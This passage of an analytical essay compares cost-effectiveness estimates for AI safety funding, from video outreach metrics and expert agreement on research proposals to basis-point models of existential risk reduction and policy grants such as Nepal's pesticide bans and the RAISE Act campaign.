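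Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short clips about AI safety, pointed out that the minute count for his TikTok clips was about ten times too low. With the corrected count and Abramovitch's own cost estimate, the clips came to 160 minutes per dollar instead of 18.

Better records can fix errors like these, but the quality factors are a matter of judgment. Abramovitch chose them himself after watching many of the videos and talking with Chen. He gave Trazzi's clips a combined quality of 0.1, and Trazzi gave them 1.0, so the same clips yield either 16 or 160 adjusted minutes per dollar. For Trazzi's longer videos, the two figures were 0.2 and 2.7. Trazzi was judging his own work, and he gave his longer videos the top score for alignment because they match his own values, which Abramovitch's definition allows.

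Miles's audience got a factor of 12, three times that of Rational Animations, a channel with far more expensive videos. Abramovitch had asked about 50 people, mostly at Mox and a regular social evening, which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone mentioned Miles first. Trazzi thought this mostly reflected how long Miles had been making videos. Drew Spartz, who runs one of the top-ranked channels, suggested using what advertisers pay, which would make a view of a short clip worth between a tenth and a hundredth as much as a view of a long video. This measure has the advantage of coming from outside the field, but advertisers pay for viewers' spending power, and Abramovitch said he would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a mid-level property developer in Miami.

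### Whether minutes are the right thing to count

One commenter compared a minute watched to a net distributed, since the value of each depends on what it leads to. Michael Dickens suspected that viewers' first minutes matter much more than their hundredth, so he ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's clips came first, with 217 views per dollar, but fell to fifth when he combined views with minutes.

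Trazzi proposed a different measure in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), arguing that if the aim is to get people to act, an evaluator should count actions. Siliconversations, a small channel that wasn't in Abramovitch's ranking, had made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A video that Rational Animations made with the campaign group ControlAI got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organizations, led to many fewer emails, which would put its rate below 0.15%.

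Abramovitch had already agreed in the comments that he wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. He defended minutes watched as a proxy for these and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. He thought the value of a video rose a little more slowly than its length, but not slowly enough to matter much. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Chen thought even made-up numbers were good to have as a first step toward public estimates.

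The emails show that two videos can have enormous differences that minutes watched don't capture. But emails are another intermediate outcome, and counting them favors the fastest effects. Trazzi conceded that a video might start a career change that takes years, which a count of immediate actions would miss. He therefore suggested extra factors for how original a video is and how neglected its role is, though evaluators could disagree about both.

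Surveys could come closer to measuring the effect on viewers. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in newspapers, described surveys in which an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI could cause human extinction. A similar survey could compare a short clip with a podcast on the same scale, though it would not show what people did as a result of changing their minds.

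### How far experts agree about research

The center's relevance weights assume that experts can tell more useful safety research from less useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested something close to this while building a benchmark for AI models. They had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 safety research proposals, which ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

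Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which reached 68% only for revised scores that the researcher held with strong confidence. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals whose scores also differed by at least two points, and capped how often any proposal could appear. They estimate that other researchers agree with the expert labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed with the labels 60% of the time.

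Even when one expert is confident that one proposal is much better than another, a second expert prefers the other proposal about a quarter of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading would not remove the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

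Real grantmakers may do better than this. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, including the discussion. The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because one AI system wrote them all and filtered out the weaker ones. Grantmakers can also look at an applicant's earlier work. The center's weights compare whole topics, which might be easier than comparing proposals. But agreement is a lenient test, because experts who agree can all be wrong.

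The alternative is to judge research by its results. *TastyBench* uses the speed at which papers gather citations, though it notes that this may be a flawed proxy. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results directly. Human experts and AI models designed experiments for eight AI research problems, and a separate AI system carried them out. Each attempt was scored on data that the designer had not seen. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

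This works because every problem had a numerical score that the designers could improve within 40 hours of computing. Some safety research has scores like that, and one of the tasks involved making a model resist hostile prompts. But no score measures whether a project made a catastrophe less likely.

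## Estimates that run through to risk reduced or lives saved

Some people have still estimated the last step, which is how much a program lowers the chance of catastrophe. Most of their results can be converted to basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk removed per $1 billion. With 8 billion people alive, removing one basis point saves 800,000 lives on average, so a program that does this for $1 billion saves a life for $1,250. Nets in Uganda, at about $5,000 per death averted, save as many lives per dollar as a program that removes 0.25 basis points per $1 billion.

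This unit doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future, so two people who disagree about whether that number is 10²⁰ or 10⁴⁰ can still agree that a grant removes one basis point of risk. But they need to measure the risk over the same period. Halving the risk for one decade removes half of the total risk if the danger ends with that decade, but very little if the danger lasts for centuries.

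### From one career to basis points

A simple model on the EA Forum counts in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or a hundredth of a basis point. The model assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk from AI by 20 percentage points, and that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the number of people. With 350 people in the field, one more career removes about

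20% ÷ ln(100,000) ÷ 350 ≈ 50 microdooms

The published figure is 49 microdooms removed by one more career. On the same curve, the 350 people already in the field have removed about 10 percentage points of risk, half of what the ideal workforce could achieve. The result depends on this very generous view of what a small field has achieved. It also falls as the field grows, to 16 microdooms with the 1,100 people counted in 2025.

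The model has two variants. The first assumes that growth from 350 people to 10,000 lowers the risk by 10 percentage points and that everyone contributes equally, so each career removes 10 microdooms. The second assumes that the 350 people have together lowered the risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them produced 90% of that reduction. The median researcher then accounts for 31 microdooms and the average one for 286.

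Converting these figures to dollars requires the cost of a career. The Oxford Prioritisation Project's 2017 model of MIRI put the cost of a researcher's career there at about $1.8 million, within a range of $1 million to $3 million. At $1.8 million per career, 49 microdooms per career is about 270 basis points of risk reduced per $1 billion, 10 microdooms is about 56, and one microdoom, the least a new researcher would achieve in the EA Forum model, is about 5.6.

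### Comparisons without an absolute result

Other models estimate only whether one kind of work is more cost-effective than another. David Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with research on resilient foods, which people could keep producing for several years if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. Their model covers a full-scale nuclear war and other catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. It gives about a 95% chance that the next dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety, and about 60% for the hundred-millionth dollar. With inputs from another researcher, Anders Sandberg, the figures are about 100% and 80%.

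Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, ran the model with a third set of inputs and got 50% and 15%. Sempere endorsed the 50% but thought the 15% was too low. The main disagreements were about cost overruns and how much the research would help in a disaster. Sempere no longer trusted the 95% but still considered the case for work on resilient foods fairly solid, because it had held up under much less favorable assumptions.

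Nuño Sempere tested whether GiveWell's kind of evaluation could work for organizations that aim to improve the long-term future. The attempt did not produce a comparable figure for any of them. Producing one would have required a number for every remaining uncertainty and a common unit for the results. For one research center, Sempere instead skimmed the researchers' past work and judged, by Sempere's own values, how much it mattered for the long-term future. Sempere classed about 5 researchers as aligned with those values, 4 as uncertain and 14 as unaligned or unproductive. Commenters called this "almost unfairly subjective". Sempere also reported significant mistakes in similar earlier work, in 2 of 24 grant evaluations and at least 3 of 10 evaluations of prize-winning posts.

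Michael Dickens recently compared general work on AI alignment with work to make an aligned AI value the welfare of animals. The animal problem matters in his model only if people solve alignment, which he gives a 12% chance, and if an aligned AI would not be good for animals anyway, which he gives 30%. He thinks the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve, and that $1 spent on it now has the effect of $1 to $10 because it draws in other people. The averages of those ranges are about 12 and 4:

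12 × 4 × 12% × 30% ≈ 1.7

A dollar therefore buys 1.7 times as much useful progress on the animal problem as on alignment, or 2.7 times as much if only animals count. Without the bonus for drawing people in, general alignment work is instead the better use of a dollar, by a factor of 1.5.

Dickens set every input himself. He is especially uncertain about how much harm an aligned AI would do if it were bad for animals, compared with the good it would do if it were good for them. He assumes the harm would be 1% to 10% as large as the good, but says someone could defend a figure of 100 times as large or more. If the harm were more than about 2.3 times as large, solving alignment alone would do animals more harm than good in expectation, because a 30% chance of the harm would outweigh a 70% chance of the benefit.

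His inputs also imply an absolute estimate of how much extra spending would raise the chance of solving alignment. He puts the cost of solving it between $1 billion and $1 trillion, with a 25% chance that it is below $32 billion. If that 25% is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a 12% chance of success corresponds to total spending of about $5.2 billion. Another $1 billion would then raise the chance by about 1.3 percentage points, or 130 basis points. This figure is approximate because his model uses a range for future spending instead of a single sum.

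### Rethink Priorities and the small AI project

The research group Rethink Priorities has built the most developed models of this kind. In a 2023 report for the group, Laura Duffy asked whether work on existential risk is worth funding if only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years count. The report describes twelve scenarios for spending $100 million. Each specifies the probability that the spending affects the risk at all, the probability that the effect is good, the size of the reduction if it succeeds, and the size of the harm if it backfires.

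Scenario 4, for example, has a 90% chance of an effect and a 90% chance that the effect is good. Success removes 0.5 to 5 basis points per $1 billion, and harm is 10% to 60% as large. If these are 90% ranges on log-normal distributions, their averages are 2.0 and 0.28, and the expected reduction matches the published one:

90% × (90% − 10% × 0.28) × 2.0 ≈ 1.6 basis points per $1 billion

The nine scenarios that Duffy considered at least possible range from 0.15 to 7.2 basis points. She labeled the other three, which range from 55 to 567 basis points, implausible.

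In November of the same year, Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause model, a web tool that compares global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each input, and the tool draws 150,000 random combinations. For each one, it also randomly simulates whether the project works, backfires or does nothing, and whether a catastrophe happens. The result is in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs) averted, where one DALY is roughly a lost year of healthy life.

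One template is a small project on AI misalignment, with the defaults already mentioned of a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good. A commenter on the tool's announcement noticed that the template for an AI "megaproject", which costs billions of dollars, was slightly more likely to fail. Its default was a 97.3% chance of no effect, also with a 70% chance that any effect is good. If the megaproject backfires, the harm is 30% as large as the benefit would have been, so the chance of harm cancels only 13% of the expected benefit.

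If the small project succeeds, it lowers existential risk by 0.000001 to 0.000055, which is 0.01 to 0.55 basis points. The average is about 0.156 if this is again a 90% range on a log-normal distribution. With the megaproject's setting for harm, the expected reduction is

3.6% × (70% − 30% × 0.3) × 0.156 ≈ 0.0034 basis points

To remove 1 basis point per $1 billion, the project could cost no more than $3.4 million.

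These settings also show why the tool has trouble estimating the project's value. The project has a good effect that prevents an extinction in only about one run in 2.5 million, so a batch of 150,000 runs has about a 6% chance of including even one such case. Rethink Priorities found that, with a long future, the average value of such work swung between positive and negative from one batch to the next and settled only after billions of runs.

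Another commenter thought that more than $8 billion should buy better than a 3% chance of success. Derek Shiller and the rest of the team were pessimistic about what money could do. They thought the technical problem might be too hard to solve at any price, or so easy that someone would solve it anyway, and that companies and governments might ignore the solution. But they accepted that a megaproject could plausibly have a higher chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect was good.

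A user who ran the megaproject with the default horizon of 1,000 years got 154 DALYs per $1,000. The same settings gave 21 for a program at GiveWell's funding bar and 719 for campaigns to improve the lives of chickens. If 10 billion people live on Earth throughout that period, 154 DALYs per $1,000 is a reduction in existential risk of about 0.15 basis points per $1 billion. The commenter who had criticized the 3% chance of success calculated that the megaproject's settings amount to about a 0.6% reduction in existential risk over the next century, for $8 billion to $20 billion. The 0.6% seems more likely to mean a share of the existing risk, which would match the 0.15 figure if the starting risk is 2% to 5%. If it means percentage points, the reduction would be 3 to 7.5 basis points per $1 billion.

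None of these defaults is a considered estimate. The team had planned to choose the best available numbers but could not agree on them, and it told users to put very little trust in the ones it published. One commenter replied that many users would use the defaults anyway.

### How far apart the results are

The table shows each result in basis points per $1 billion. It also includes Eli Lifland's estimate, which Duffy cites, and two that appeared earlier: the 2026 career calculator and Shulman and Thornley's program for governments.

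| Model | Result | Basis points per $1 billion | How the conversion works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdooms, diminishing returns | 49 microdooms per career | 270 | $1.8 million per career |
| Dickens, alignment work | 12% chance of solving alignment | About 130 | Effect of $1 billion beyond $5.2 billion |
| Microdooms, equal contributions | 10 microdooms per career | 56 | $1.8 million per career |
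| Hazem, with a 25% risk | 32,000 lives per research year | 18 | $200,000 per research year, 90 billion people at stake |
| Lifland | $125 to $1,250 per life | 1 to 10 | 8 billion people at stake |
| Rethink Priorities, nine possible scenarios | 0.15 to 7.2 basis points | 0.15 to 7.2 | None needed |
| Hazem, with the mistaken 0.75% risk | 970 lives per research year | 0.5 | As above |
| Rethink Priorities, AI megaproject | 154 DALYs per $1,000 | 0.15 | 10 billion people for 1,000 years |
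| Shulman and Thornley, all risks together | 0.1 percentage points for $400 billion | 0.025 | Division |

The highest figure is about 11,000 times the lowest, or 1,800 times without the broad government program. A commenter on the cross-cause model collected people's proposed thresholds for funding work on existential risk, and their median was about 2.2 basis points per $1 billion. Four of the estimates in the table are clearly above that median, three are clearly below it, and two have ranges that include it.

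Most of the spread comes from the chance of a catastrophe and the share of that risk that more work would remove. The microdoom model and Hazem's original calculator differ by a factor of about 500. In the microdoom model, each doubling of the field lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points. In Hazem's, it lowers the risk by 5% of 0.75%, or about 0.04 points. This difference accounts for a factor of 32. Assumptions about the size and cost of the field account for another factor of 5, and Hazem's allowance for work that others would have done anyway accounts for a factor of 3.

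With the catastrophe risk corrected to 25%, Hazem's inputs also give about 1.2 points per doubling, so one mistaken number accounts for nearly all of that factor of 32. In the twelve Rethink Priorities scenarios, the result depends most on the assumed size of a successful reduction, which varies by a factor of about 360. The chances of having an effect and of doing harm together change the result by a factor of about 11.

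### When the ranking against bed nets changes

Duffy's report estimates that bed nets avert 19.1 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 188 in Scenario 4, about ten times as many. Scenario 3 is identical to Scenario 4 except that a project with any effect has a 55% chance of doing good instead of 90%. The estimate then falls to 88 DALYs averted per $1,000, still more than four times the figure for nets.

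Existential risk work keeps its advantage over nets partly because the report limits the harm to a fraction of the benefit. Duffy lists this limit among the assumptions that favor existential risk work. If the harm were as large as the benefit, Scenario 3 would reduce risk by only about 0.18 basis points per $1 billion, nearly the same as the 0.16 or so that nets are equivalent to in this model.

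The length of the future makes a much larger difference. The reduction in risk needed to match 19.1 DALYs per $1,000 depends on how many years of life extinction would destroy:

| Years of life that count | Total | Basis points per $1 billion needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining years of people now alive | 2.47 × 10¹¹ | 0.8 |
| 8 billion people for 150 years | 1.2 × 10¹² | 0.16 |
| 10 billion people for 1,000 years | 10¹³ | 0.02 |
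| 10 billion people for 1.6 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00001 |

At 0.15 basis points, the AI megaproject would be less cost-effective than nets in the first row, roughly equal in the second and far more cost-effective in the others. Rethink Priorities found that, in the long run, the result depends mostly on when humanity's successors die out and how fast they spread through space. A critic said that the tool's defaults undervalued the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another commenter replied that a future as large as the critic had in mind would require extinction risk to stay almost zero for an immense time.

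The comparison is also uneven. As one commenter pointed out, the tool adds up the benefits of preventing extinction over 1,000 years but takes the value of a health program as given. It leaves out whatever a child who survives malaria or a village that becomes richer adds to later generations.

Everything so far assumes that donors want the highest average result, but many people don't. Given a choice between saving 10 lives for certain and taking a gamble that could save 1,000, someone who cares only about the average takes the gamble whenever its chance of success is above 1%. In a Twitter poll by Duffy, about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%, which Duffy used as a guide to moderate risk aversion. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* sets out formal versions of risk aversion.

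The 2023 report applies several of them. A donor may dislike spending that makes no difference or does harm. A milder version counts any change in the probability of a catastrophe as a difference, even if no catastrophe would have happened. A third donor mainly wants to avoid the worst states of the world, such as extinction. The report gives most of the results as logarithms, which convert to roughly these values per $1,000:

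| Program | No risk aversion | Dislikes making no difference or doing harm | Dislikes failing to lower the risk or raising it | Wants to avoid the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Scenario 4: likely to work, small chance of harm | 188 | 32 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 3: likely to have an effect, 45% chance that it is harm | 88 | −6 | 25 | 13 |
| Scenario 9: 80% chance of no effect, large reduction if it works | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |

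Scenario 9 is more than 40 times as cost-effective as nets for a donor who is indifferent to risk, but worse than doing nothing for a donor who dislikes wasted or harmful spending. The small AI project is less likely to succeed than any of the twelve scenarios, since it has only a 3.6% chance of having an effect, and any effect has a 30% chance of being harmful.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the attitude to risk. The second column of results comes from one of two formulas for the same attitude. The other formula gives Scenario 4 about 2, a tenth of what it gives nets, although the report describes the two formulas' results as approximately the same. In the report's table, wanting to avoid the worst outcomes shrinks Scenario 4's lead over nets from a factor of ten to about 1.3, but the text says this attitude favors existential risk work over other causes.

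A reviewer of *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, the series these models belong to, did not find it conclusive and would need more research before deciding that existential risk should not be the top priority.

By 2026, Rethink Priorities was running a fund that divides donations among other funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its model estimates each fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, under eight attitudes to risk. It then scores the funds according to 14 worldviews, instead of looking for one answer as the group had done earlier. The worldviews differ in how much weight they give to animals, risk and the future.

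In reply to a commenter, the team confirmed that giving the last period any weight meaningfully above zero gives funds that prevent extinction a very large score. Some of the 14 worldviews give that period no weight, which stops it from deciding the whole allocation. The fund's split, last revised in May 2026 for an assumed budget of $200 million, therefore depends heavily on how much credence the team gives each worldview.

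### What agreement between the models would mean

If several of these models agreed, they wouldn't all be independent evidence, because many of them share inputs or authors. Duffy reviewed earlier estimates to learn what people in effective altruism considered plausible, then chose the scenarios, so a scenario within that range can't confirm the estimates that defined it. Dickens, who helped write the cross-cause tool, had published *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection* seven years earlier (Dickens 2016), and it also compared causes by combining estimates with a prior.

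Even models by different people can agree for poor reasons. In both the microdoom model and the corrected career calculator, each doubling of effort removes about 1.2 percentage points of risk. One derives this from a round guess about an ideal workforce, and the other from a forecast combined with a percentage that a commenter had offered as an illustration. No measurement supports either derivation, so the match could easily be a coincidence. Both also assume that benefits follow a logarithmic curve, so they would share any error in that assumption.

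Shared errors limit how much adding models can help. Suppose each estimate is typically off by a factor of 100, or 2 powers of ten. If ten models had independent errors, averaging their estimates on a logarithmic scale would reduce the standard deviation of the error to 0.6 powers of ten, a factor of about 4. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would fall only to 1.8 powers of ten, a factor of about 65, and seven or eight of the ten models would have added almost nothing.

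Rethink Priorities found a related problem in its own tool, which draws every input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads fastest through space, the expected value of preventing extinction could become massively negative. Other models that ignore this connection would not capture that possibility either.

Disagreement can be more useful than agreement because it shows which input to investigate. Denkenberger's and Sandberg's versions of the resilient foods model gave 95% and about 100%, and seemed to confirm each other until Sempere entered different numbers and got 50%. The difference raises questions that outside experts could examine, such as whether the research would run over budget and how much food it would provide after a nuclear war. Sempere's result doesn't show who was right.

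## Modeling grants that aim to change policy

Most of the AI estimates so far put a value on research or researchers. Funders also pay people to persuade governments, and a grant of that kind needs a different model. A charity that hands out nets can count them. A campaign ends with a law that passes or fails, and a law that passes might have passed a few years later anyway. The usual formula allows for both:

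good done per dollar = chance that the grant changes the policy × years brought forward × yearly benefit of the policy ÷ cost

The speed-up is the number of years by which the grant brings the policy forward, and it serves as the model's counterfactual. A speed-up of ten years is equivalent to assuming that, without the grant, the government would have had about a 10% chance of acting each year.

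### Pesticide bans in Nepal

GiveWell has applied the formula to a law whose effects it can partly check. Between 110,000 and 168,000 people a year die by suicide using pesticides. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so banning the most dangerous products should save lives even if people switch to other products. In 2017, on GiveWell's recommendation, Open Philanthropy gave $1.3 million to start the Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention, which identifies the products involved and helps regulators ban them. Two years later, Nepal banned two pesticides that accounted for about 55% of its pesticide suicides, or some 700 deaths a year.

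GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* (2021) estimates that the bans will prevent about 380 deaths a year. GiveWell was 95% confident that Nepal would not have acted without the center, and assumed a speed-up of nine years:

95% × 9 years × 380 deaths a year ≈ 3,250 deaths averted

That is $400 per death averted. GiveWell valued each death averted at about 66 units, so by the estimates of the time the grant was roughly 49 times as good as cash. GiveWell's fuller calculation gave 44 times. The low and high columns below are illustrative. The low figure for yearly deaths is a tenth of Nepal's pesticide suicides, and the high figure assumes perfect enforcement.

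| Input | Low | GiveWell | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the center caused the bans | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Years brought forward | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Deaths averted each year | 130 | 380 | 560 |
| Cost per death averted | $6,700 | $400 | $155 |
| Multiple of cash | 3x | 49x | 126x |

All three columns assume the bans happened. When GiveWell made the grant, two staff members put the chance of a ban in Nepal at 33% and 55%. Multiplying by those probabilities would have lowered the 49x to between 16x and 27x. They put the chance of a national ban in India at 5% and 10%, and of a ban in an Indian state at 15% and 35%, and later counted both as not having happened. Three outcomes can't show whether the staff forecast well, but few funders of advocacy publish any outcomes for their forecasts.

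The bans may also prevent fewer deaths than modeled. In 2017 one of the two forecasters gave only a 20% chance that pesticide suicides would fall by more than 15% in the three years after a ban, while preventing 380 deaths a year would mean a fall of about 30%. (He did not yet know which products Nepal would ban.) After an earlier Nepali ban, in 2006, researchers took about ten years to detect an effect on suicide rates, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* (2021). A similar delay would not necessarily reduce the grant's benefit, since a later ban passed without the grant would also have been slow to work. But the funder would have to decide on the next grant before seeing the results of the last one.

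GiveWell recommended about $7 million more in January 2021, estimating the cost-effectiveness at roughly 50x. About half of the lives it expected to save were in China, where the center had not begun work and GiveWell gave it a 30% chance of affecting policy. Coefficient Giving has given the center over $20 million in total.

### Where nine years comes from

GiveWell says it has no primary data on how many years an advocacy program speeds up a policy change. Its staff start with a period that seems reasonable, then adjust it after talking to experts and looking at other countries. For pesticides, they started with GiveWell's default of ten years for policy change and subtracted one because other governments were already moving toward bans. GiveWell offers little support for the ten-year default. If the speed-up were five years instead of nine, the estimated cost-effectiveness of the 2021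 grant would fall from about 52x to 29x.

A shorter speed-up can be easier to defend. In 2022 GiveWell funded the health nonprofit PATH to help Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduce a malaria vaccine, and assumed this would bring the rollout forward by 12 months. An international fund had already guaranteed the money for the vaccine, so the main question was how soon health workers would start giving it. GiveWell is now fairly confident that the grant brought the rollout forward by a year.

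The estimated chance of success is no more certain than the estimated speed-up. GiveWell's *Public Health Regulation Update* (2021) warns that its models rest on best guesses about the chance of affecting regulation and could be far too high or too low in any given case. It adds that governments often enforce such rules poorly. India's limits on lead in paint took effect in 2017, and a survey the next year found that many smaller manufacturers were ignoring them.

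### India's deworming days

Indian schools give children deworming pills on a national deworming day, held once or twice a year. Since 2013, GiveWell has directed about $10 million to Evidence Action to help state governments run it. The charity's staff warn officials when drug contracts are about to expire, train teachers and survey schools afterwards. This work poses a similar modeling problem to campaigning, because the government delivers the pills and the grant affects only how many children get them.

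GiveWell's *Lookback* (September 2025) concludes that the grants broadly had the impact GiveWell expected and that it would make them again. Those expectations were loose, because GiveWell had never estimated the cost-effectiveness of this help. It had relied on its model of deworming in Africa and on the argument that, with so many children, raising coverage by a few percentage points would justify the grant's cost.

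In five states with government data, coverage rose from about 55% before Evidence Action began helping to about 80% three years later. If Evidence Action caused the whole increase, the grants were worth about 25x. But it had picked states with low coverage, which might have been catching up anyway. GiveWell's best guess is 8x, with 2x and 16x as the 25th and 75th percentiles, so it credits the charity with roughly a third of the rise. That range covers only the uncertainty about what coverage would otherwise have been, not the much larger uncertainty about whether deworming raises incomes.

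GiveWell can't narrow the range now because it did not pay for coverage surveys before the work started. Later surveys by Evidence Action found coverage that was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than government records show. Studies that the charity supported found large falls in worm infections where government studies found much smaller ones. Officials praised the charity's help, but its staff were present when they did.

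GiveWell (2026) reviewed this program and four similar ones, together worth about $45 million, and found the same problem elsewhere. Evidence Action's surveys showed a 34 percentage point increase in the share of schoolchildren taking iron supplements, while government data showed an increase of 17 points. GiveWell plans to collect data before programs begin and to build simpler models. It regrets the time it spent on a model of a water treatment grant in India. The model assumed that other states would copy the program between years 3 and 14.

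### How far apart two funders, or two estimates, can be

Coefficient Giving funds much more policy work than GiveWell does. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) acknowledges that it has to make judgment calls about how often policy grants succeed and how long their effects last, and that GiveWell might be more skeptical. The two organizations compared their estimates for a sample of each other's grants in 2022 and again in 2025. They nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants were 1.27 times GiveWell's in 2022 and about three times in 2025. The samples and the researchers had changed, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the policy assumptions. A factor of three is not large for models of AI safety grants, but these two organizations have worked together for years, and organizations without that history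 would probably disagree by more.

Climate advocacy better illustrates how wide a realistic range of estimates may be. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, estimated that future projects by the Clean Air Task Force, a US advocacy group, would avert about 31 tonnes of greenhouse gas per dollar on optimistic assumptions. Johannes Ackva, who leads climate research at Founders Pledge, later said that the analysis "radically underestimated the real uncertainty in both directions".

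Ackva's informed guess for Founders Pledge's own climate fund is a 95% range of $0.0001 to $10 per tonne. If the uncertainty is log-normal, the median is about 32 tonnes per dollar, almost the same as the 2018 figure. The mean is about 2,300 tonnes per dollar, because a small chance of an enormous success dominates the average. A doner who goes by expected value would therefore rate the fund more than 70 times higher than the median suggests, because the estimate is so uncertain. Karnofsky's skeptical prior was meant to prevent uncertainty from raising a fund's rating in this way.

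### A seat in Congress

Few people have published estimates like these for AI policy. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores* called careful public calculations "vanishingly rare" and said Open Philanthropy had published nothing close. Part of the reason is that campaigns have opponents. Neyman, who wrote the post, said little about competing political opportunities because most of them were sensitive.

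Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, announced a run for Congress in October 2025. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated how much a donation would raise his chance of winning. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of winning one more vote at $300. An extra $300,000 would then raise his chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or one point for about $190,000. Neyman valued money given on the first day at 2.5 times as much because it attracts endorsements. After a 10% deduction for the spending it might provoke from opponents, the estimated cost of a first-day donation was $85,000 per point, equivalent to $8.5 million for a whole seat.

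The effect on existential risk takes one more line:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 2 basis points

The 5% is the difference in risk between wise and unwise decisions by the US government. Congress accounts for 10% of those decisions, and Bores would make Congress 2% better. The doubling allows for higher offices he might reach later. The result is about $4 million per basis point, or 235 basis points per $1 billion, close to the most optimistic estimate for AI research. (No campaign for Congress could use $1 billion, of course.)

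Dickens checked the election half in *Epistemic Spot Check* and thought its structure was very reasonable. His 50% range for the price of one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000, mostly because he was less sure what a vote costs. He thought another five to ten hours of research could improve that input. He did not try to model how a seat leads to laws, or how laws lower risk, which he considered much harder. Someone who replaced Neyman's percentages with 2%, 5% and 1%, and dropped the doubling, would get 0.1 basis points instead of 2. More reading would not settle which percentages were right.

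Neyman's allowance for backlash soon became relevant. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from AI executives, named Bores as its first target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that the attacks would strengthen his reputation, so it was open to dispute whether they would hurt or help him. Neyman had thought the fund would probably get involved however little Bores raised, while Dickens suspected that the 10% deduction was too small. In the spring, Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) gave a lower estimate of a donation's effect, despite a higher chance of a close result. One election can't test either estimate, since a candidate with a 20% chance of winning could win or lose regardless of how much $85,000 changes those odds.

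### A ban on superintelligence

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on AI far more capable than people, published an even bolder estimate in *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (2026). It put the chance at about 30% with $500 million a year. By these figures, each dollar beyond the first $50 million adds, on average, less than a quarter as much to the chance of a ban as each dollar of the first $50 million.

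Two authors estimated the probabilities separately, "mostly by gut feeling", and arrived at similar numbers. One had started by multiplying the chances of passing each obstacle, but gave up because listing more obstacles can make the product arbitrarily low. Readers objected that the post didn't explain why the larger budget would give 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%, and ControlAI changed the title. ControlAI's evidence consists of intermediate outcomes. In five months, with about one staff member in the US, it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices.

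To convert a 10% chance of success into basis points of risk reduction, a modeler also needs to estimate how many years of funding the campaign requires and how much risk a ban would remove. If the campaign takes five years and a ban removes 5 percentage points of risk, the expected reduction is 200 basis points per $1 billion with a 10% chance of success, and 6 with a 0.3% chance.

### What a model of the RAISE Act would need

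As the legislature passed it in 2025, the RAISE Act covered companies that spend over $100 million on training a model. They had to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents to the state and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or doing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December, after Neyman had warned that negotiations might weaken it. Suppose a funder wanted to know what its grant to one of the bill's supporters had achieved:

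| Question | Pesticide bans in Nepal | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have passed anyway? | An official said suicide had not been a major focus before the center's work | Bores spent much of his political capital on it, so a supporter's share is unclear |
| How much sooner did it pass? | Nine years, by judgment | Unknown, and California had just adopted a similar law |
| How much harm does it address? | About 700 deaths a year | A catastrophe that forecasters give a chance of 0.38% to 25% |
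| What share does it remove? | Hospital data suggest that substitutes are about 80% less lethal | No data, and companies might do much of it anyway |
| Will it last? | Farmers can buy banned products smuggled from India | Legislators could repeal it, or Congress could override it |

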